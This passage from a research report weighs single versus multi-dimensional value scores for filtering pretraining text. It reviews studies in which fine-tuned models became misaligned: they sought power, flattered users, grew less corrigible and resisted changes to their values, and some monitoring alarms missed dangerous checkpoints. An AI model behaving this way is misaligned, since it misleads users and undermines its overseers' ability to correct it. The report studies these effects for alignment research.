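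Adding more components doesn't settle the question either, because each one also brought in a different kind of text. Accuracy rose from 57.1% with one component to 61.7% with two, 62.6% with three and 65.6% with four, stayed at 65.6% with five, and reached 66.5% with six. A better control would divide the corpus by topic and take the documents with the highest first-component scores from each topic. If this matched ODiS, one dimension plus variety would be enough. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that performance fell when uniform sampling replaced a method that considered both quality and diversity, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

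*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) selected web pages with a classifier that scores their resemblance to a high-quality collection, and models did better on downstream tests as the selection became stricter. The damage that He and colleagues found from top-scoring text may therefore be specific to certain scores and cutoffs.

### Single scores that did well

Two other projects combined several scores into one number and still beat every separate score they tested. The first, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, used 25 scores. Eleven were simple statistics such as word count, three measured similarity to books, Wikipedia or mathematical text, and eleven came from trained models, including QuRating's four. The method searches for good weights in five steps:

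1. Draw random weights for the 25 scores.
2. Select the documents with the highest weighted sum and train a very small model on them.
3. Measure how well that model predicts held-out text.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and fit a regression that predicts the result from the weights.
5. Use the regression to search many other combinations, and average the best ones.

Zhuang and colleagues then used these weights to select 30 billion tokens and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 47.01% on eight tests, compared with 43.78% for randomly selected text and 46.16% for the best single score, QuRating's educational value. The advantage over random selection was 1.73 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.12 points at 7.2 billion.

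They also compared the learned weights with simpler rules. The four scores in the first column are their own ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness:

| Rule | 4 scores | 11 model-based scores | All 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 44.13% | 45.49% | 44.65% |
| Minimum on every score | 45.17% | – | – |
| Learned weights | 46.35% | 46.60% | 47.01% |

Selecting text by the plain average of the four ratings did worse than selecting by any single rating, which gave results from 45.26% to 45.89%. Professionalism measures how much expertise a text requires and readability measures how easy it is to read, so the two probably conflict, which may partly explain the result. Requiring a minimum on every rating did better than the average but still slightly worse than the weakest single rating. Zhuang and colleagues say the minimum rule removed too much text,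 since one low score was enough to exclude a document.

The learned weights are close to equal. Equal weights would be 4% each, and 22 of the 25 are between 3.7% and 5.6%. Only writing style (0.05%), average word length (0.65%) and cleanliness (1.17%) received much less. If the scores were standardized, normally distributed and uncorrelated, the learned total would correlate at 0.95 with a plain average, and the two would share about three quarters of their top 5% of documents. Weights this similar seem unlikely to account for the whole gap of 2.4 points. Differences in the scores' spread may also have hurt the plain average. If it used raw scores, for example, word count would have overwhelmed any rating from 0 to 5.

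In the second project, *FIRE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first put QuRating's four scores on a common scale. For each score, they ranked the corpus, divided it into bands and had GPT-4o compare documents from each band with randomly chosen ones. A band's share of wins became the new score for documents at that level. They then added up the four new scores, giving more weight to those whose top-ranked documents won most often and less to those that correlated strongly with the others.

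Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, had these average scores on eight tests:

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 47.5% |
| Best single score (facts and trivia) | 48.1% |
| Plain average of four standardized scores | 47.1% |
| Highest of the four rescaled scores | 47.9% |
| Merged top documents from each score | 47.7% |
| One score from a prompt covering all four attributes | 47.8% |
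| FIRE | 50.0% |

A version that recalculated the weights as it narrowed the selection reached 50.4%. Skipping the common scale lowered FIRE's result by 3.3 points, compared with 2 for ignoring the correlations and 0.2 for ignoring how often the best documents won, so the rescaling mattered more than the weights. A rating can rise steadily while a document's usefulness levels off or falls, and no choice of weights in a simple sum can correct that. The same could be true of value scores, so a page that scores 5 for care may be no better to train on than one that scores 4.

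FIRE also shows that selecting by a single number doesn't have to narrow the range of text. In Xu and colleagues' plots, the top documents by combined score covered a wider range than the top documents on any single attribute. Wettig and colleagues found that sampling was at least as good as taking the highest-rated text for every attribute, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite with the combined score. Merging the top documents from each score, their closest baseline to ODiS, scored 2.3 points lower than FIRE.

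GPT-4's ratings agreed less with human ratings when one prompt covered all four attributes. On 3,000 documents, the correlation for required expertise was 0.77 when GPT-4 judged that attribute alone and 0.32 when it judged all four together. For writing style, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72. This is another reason to rate attributes separately, even if the developer plans to combine the scores later.

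A third project got good results from a single overall score. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, asked GPT-4 why some texts were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict. From its answers they derived 13 criteria, such as accuracy, coherence and originality, and added an overall score. They trained a small model to rate text from 1 to 5 on all 14. A model trained on text with an overall score of 5 averaged 49.1% on ten tests. Models trained on text selected by the individual criteria averaged 46.9% to 48.7%, and one trained on text with an overall score of 1 averaged 38.4%.

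Peng and colleagues credit the overall score's success to its high correlation with the other criteria. If one answer contained all 14 ratings, a halo effect could account for some of that correlation. The overall score was also not a strict filter, since 32% of the documents from Common Crawl, a large web archive, received a 5. A random sample of those documents would still be varied.

The gain over random text is less certain than the gain over the other criteria. The 44.9% score for random text and the other baseline test scores match those of Wettig and colleagues to the decimal, so Peng and colleagues seem to have reused the earlier results. Their own selections, however, came from a larger pool of 447 billion tokens. Some of the 4.2-point advantage could come from other differences between the two projects.

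A plain average of the scores did worse than the best single score in both projects that tested one, while a carefully built combined score did better. But building the combined scores required a standard of success. Meta-rater chose its weights by how well small models predicted text, and FIRE relied on GPT-4o's judgments of what was useful for training. A developer who wants a model to be both kind and honest has no comparable standard until someone decides how much each value matters.

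### A selection experiment for values

An experiment on values could avoid that decision by fixing the selection rules in advance and measuring each value separately in the trained models. Researchers would rate a corpus for care, fairness, honesty and autonomy on a signed scale, with a separate call for each value. They would then select equal numbers of tokens by three rules:

- **Average:** standardize the four scores and take the documents with the highest average.
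- **Minimum thresholds:** require the same minimum standardized score on every value, and lower it until enough documents pass.
- **Separate attributes:** take a quarter of the tokens from the top of each value's ranking, replacing duplicates with the next document on the list.

Some developers already require minimum scores for other kinds of data. *OmniEdu* (2026), which describes models for teaching, keeps a training example only if it scores at least 3 out of 5 on every relevant dimension and at least 4 on critical ones such as correctness. A filter for value scores could set a higher minimum for honesty.

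The three rules can produce very different corpora. Suppose the four values are uncorrelated and normally distributed, all documents are the same length, and each rule keeps a tenth of them. The kept documents would then differ in honesty as follows:

| Rule | Average honesty, in standard deviations above the corpus mean | Below the corpus median for honesty | In the corpus's most honest 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
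| Average | 0.88 | 16% | 12% |
| Minimum thresholds | 0.70 | 11% | 5% |
| Separate attributes | 0.56 | 38% | 26% |

Selecting by the average score gives the most honest corpus overall. Minimum thresholds keep the fewest documents below the median, but the thresholds have to be low, since each must let through 56% of documents to keep a tenth of the corpus. Separate selection keeps the most exceptionally honest documents but also the most below the median, because a document chosen for care can have any level of honesty. Separate selection could produce the most honest model if models learn mainly from outstanding examples, but minimum thresholds should do better if a few bad examples do a lot of damage.

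Researchers should check how much the three selections overlap before training anything. If the ratings correlate almost perfectly, all three rules will keep nearly the same pages and the experiment can't detect a difference.

The selections should also have the same mix of topics, because otherwise a difference between the models could come from genre instead of values. When Wettig and colleagues kept a tenth of a collection of personal web pages, favoring those that required more expertise, they retained 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows but only 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for care would probably bring in more advice columns, and selecting for honesty might bring in more technical manuals.

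To help rule out diversity as the explanation, an experiment could also train on a random sample and on a random draw from a wide range of documents with high average scores, like the wide selections in the ODiS experiment. If separate selection does better only because its text is more varied, the wide draw should do about as well.

The cutoff needs testing too, because a rule that works better than others at one cutoff and model size may work worse at another. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the best choice was to keep the top three quality tiers for the smallest models and the top six for the largest.

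A well-funded team could run this experiment. Each of Wettig and colleagues' training runs took the equivalent of 200 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training, so five selections with three runs each would take about 3,000 hours. The repeated runs are necessary because ODiS reports two results for apparently the same setup that differ by 0.7 points. If all three rules produced models that were equally caring, fair, honest and respectful of autonomy, a developer could use the plain average even if the ratings clearly had several dimensions.

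## Whether trained models keep the traits apart

Different selection rules could produce equally good models if training on one value also changed the others. For example, a model trained on dishonest text might become less caring and less fair as well as less honest. In that case, removing text that is low in any one value would improve the model on all of them, and confusing a dishonest document with an unkind one would do little harm.

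How much is lost by averaging the scores depends on how much training on one value spills over to the others. Suppose that one more point of honesty in a corpus raises the trained model's honesty by one unit and each of its other three values by s units, and that the same holds for care, fairness and autonomy. One corpus has documents like the essay on hiding a diagnosis (5, 4, 1, 2), and another has documents like the guide to consent (1, 2, 5, 4). Both have the same average, but the second scores 4 points higher on honesty and produces a more honest model, by 4 × (1 − s) units. The gap is 4 with no spillover, 3 if s is 0.25, and 0.4 if s is 0.9. If s is negative, the models differ in honesty by more than the 4 points between the document scores, so even more is lost by averaging.

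### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for a large spillover comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. On 168 prompts from outside those topics, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned.

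These rates show that bad behavior spreads across topics, but not whether it spreads across values. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations. A single misalignment rate hides that difference. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the spread of bad behavior but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

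### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to look for traits inside a model. The method needs only the name of a trait and a short description of it:

1. An automated pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite.
2. The model answers both kinds, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text.
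3. They subtract the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it, as Cho and colleagues did to find a direction for morality. The result is the persona vector.
4. To check the vector, they add it to the activations while the model writes. Adding the "evil" vector makes the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector makes it flatter the user.

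Researchers can then score a text without a rater. They run the text through the model and project the model's activations onto the vector, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Anthropic uses these projections to calculate a "projection difference", an estimate of how much a training example would strengthen the trait.

The team tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations, fine-tuning models on examples with high, random and low projection differences. The high examples strengthened the trait compared with the random ones, and the low examples usually weakened it. This pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked innocent, such as answers to vague questions that taught models to make things up. A rater scoring documents for honesty would probably miss such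 examples, whether the rubric has one attribute or twelve.

One of the test datasets contained school mathematics problems with mistaken answers. After training on it, the model showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), although the answers were neither malicious nor flattering. The joint rise suggests that a single score could be sufficient, but it doesn't prove that the traits share a direction, because one dataset can push a model in three separate directions at once. Anthropic also reports that the method predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. If all three always rose by the same amount, there would be no such differences to predict.

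### A dominant axis that misses dangerous models

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such directions are related. They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), confidence, power-seeking and sycophancy from each of four models. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Cosines were positive among the desirable traits and among the undesirable ones, and between −0.20 and −0.45 across the two groups. The desirable and undesirable traits are therefore negatively related, but far from being opposite ends of one scale.

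The team then fine-tuned the models 48 times on four datasets and recorded how far each model moved along the seven directions. One principal component captured 78.6% of the variance in these movements. Its harmful direction mostly combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. Correlations between the trait directions could have inflated the 78.6%, but the component remained dominant after the researchers corrected for them.

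This looks like strong support for a single dimension, until someone tries to use the component as a score. In two of the four models, training on ordinary mathematics moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. Nghiem and colleagues also built alarms that predict from the activations whether more than 6% of a model's answers will be misaligned, and tested them on new datasets. The data included 217 dangerous checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training:

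| Information used by the alarm | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Main component only | 18.9% |
| All seven traits | 1.8% |
| Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

Two runs of the same Llama model had moved equally far along the main component, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other. The seven-trait profile distinguished them, so the main component left out information that mattered for safety even though it accounted for almost four fifths of the variance. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together did as well as all seven traits. However, the researchers measured activations, and they warn against treating each trait's score as a clean measure of that behavior.

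### Moral concepts before any fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from whatever distinctions the model learned in pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five moral foundations in 14 models, including seven base models, which have had only pretraining. They built a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios by subtracting the average activations for scenarios about social norms. They then projected human-labeled Reddit comments onto each direction.

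All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, so the distinctions come from ordinary text rather than later safety training. But the distinctions were faint, since even in the model with the clearest separation, a comment about a foundation scored higher than a comparison comment only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some foundations were also barely distinct. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was distinct from the rest in 12. The five foundations thus form about three groups: care, sanctity, and a group containing fairness, loyalty and authority. The useful result for the four attributes in this report is that models separate care from fairness, although a person might expect these two to be the closest pair.

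The results support separate moral concepts in the models, which Yu and colleagues read as support for moral pluralism. But the directions capture which concern a text raises, not whether the text upholds it, so a model could distinguish betrayal from cruelty perfectly and still become more willing to commit both. The team also added each direction to the models' activations, and answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as expected in 68 of 70 cases. They scored each direction only on its own foundation, however, so the test does not show whether strengthening care left fairness unchanged.

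To study when traits appear, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 published checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model.

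The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. This difference in timing is evidence against a single underlying trait, but humor may have lagged only because jokes require more skill with language. Evil and impoliteness, the two most similar traits in the study, changed in parallel, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of them may be intertwined. The same could be true of care and fairness, which they didn't study. Their results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar.

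The early start matters for filtering because it means pretraining text shapes these directions from the beginning, but it doesn't show that selecting text by one value would change one trait.

### Documents about compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes closer to that question with an experiment in midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents after the main pretraining. A language model wrote about 2,700 documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that present animal welfare as part of good decision-making. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and a control model on documents about urban density. The first model showed more compassion for animals and also for people, whom the documents never mentioned.

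Other traits appeared not to change. The table compares the base model with the same model after training on the animal documents:

| Test | Base model | After animal documents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.334 | 0.321 | 0.08 |
| Corrigibility | 0.365 | 0.367 | 0.89 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat safety training) | 2.05 | 2.04 | 0.95 |

This pattern suggests that the effects are specific, since care spread from animals to people but no further. But base models answer questions poorly, and these often went off topic, so the tests may have been too insensitive to detect a change. A more detailed comparison with the urban-density model found that the compassionate model deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept deals that would change its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that the documents may make models less corrigible. Deference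 to users is the study's closest measure of respect for autonomy, so the increase in care may have come with less respect for autonomy. The study did not test honesty or fairness.

The effect also faded after ordinary instruction training. The model trained on documents initially scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on questions and answers about animals. After 5,000 ordinary training examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%.

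A follow-up found a broader effect from harmless data. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a compassionate model of this kind and fine-tuned copies on general helpfulness data or on programming data. The scores on English questions were:

| | Animal compassion | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 46.4% |
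| Programming data | 65.2% | 71.9% |

The two moral scores rose and fell together, as expected if a general factor underlies both. Intellectual humility was an exception, at 73.3% with helpfulness data and 40.0% with programming data. Style could explain part of the joint movement, because both tests give credit for mentioning considerations such as trade-offs and uncertainty. A model that learned to write short answers would lose points on both tests even if its values had not changed.

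### Good traits with bad side effects

Most of the evidence for broad effects concerns models that get worse. A model can become generally bad through one shared direction even if good traits have little in common, so this evidence doesn't show that improving one trait improves the others. Some evidence suggests that good behavior spreads too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), narrow fine-tuning on examples that followed a written constitution also made a model safer in categories of harm that the examples left out. But all of those categories concern avoiding harm, so this again shows a spread across topics rather than across traits.

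In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested 24 good and bad traits in three models. They strengthened one trait at a time, through instructions, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then scored all 24. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target. A spillover of 0.25 would preserve three of the four points in the opening example. The real spillover could be lower, because the average ignores the direction of the changes. It could also be higher for moral values alone, because some of the 24 traits, such as appetite for risk, have little to do with care or honesty. A factor analysis found three clusters of traits, which accounted for about half of the variance.

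Training for a good trait sometimes strengthened bad ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. The effect of training one trait on a second only weakly predicted the effect of training the second on the first (a correlation of 0.18 under fine-tuning). Reversing the effects of training for bad traits is therefore an unreliable way to predict the effects of training for good ones. Some changes were unrelated to the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues call these drift, and in one model they amounted to a partial return to its state before chat training.

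In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied only desirable values, using 66 from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained separate models on 49 of these values, one value per model, and measured how the training affected all 66. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would also change the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' activations was a better predictor (0.45). A rubric's definitions are therefore a poor guide to which values a model will learn together.

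However, their test can't detect a general factor. Each question makes the model choose between an action that serves one value and an action that serves another. A gain for one value is therefore a loss for the other, and a model that had improved on all 66 would look almost unchanged.

### A test with documents

Nearly all of these experiments used fine-tuning, prompts or synthetic documents, often with deliberately extreme data. A web filter makes small changes to the mix of ordinary text over much longer training. Seawell and colleagues cite one pretraining result, in which Tice and colleagues cut misalignment from 45% to 9% with documents about well-behaved AI systems. Misalignment is again a single score, so the result doesn't show which values improved.

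To measure spillover from document selection, researchers would need nine copies of one partly pretrained model. One copy would continue training on web pages that score high on honesty and another on pages that score low, with care, fairness, autonomy, topic and length matched between the two sets. Six more copies would repeat this comparison for the other three values. The ninth would train on random pages, to show how much drift any further training causes. Researchers would then test every copy on all four values and repeat the runs to estimate chance variation.

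The tests must allow a model to do well on every value at once, and the analysis must not remove the general effect. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which measures how steering a model toward one of Schwartz's values changes the others, subtracts the average strength of each value before looking for patterns. That is sensible for testing whether the values form Schwartz's circle, but here it would remove much of the effect the experiment is meant to detect. People should also rate some of the answers, because halo effects or value entanglement in a language model's ratings could be mistaken for spillover.

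The results would fill a four-by-four table, with one cell for each pair of a selected value and a tested value. Dividing the effects on other values by the effect on the selected value estimates s. If s is close to 1 for every pair, the plain average loses little. If it is near 0.25, or negative for some pairs, the developer needs the profile. The high and low selections should have separate tables, because s may be large for harmful text and small for good text. In that case, a developer could use one score to remove the worst pages and a profile to choose among the rest.
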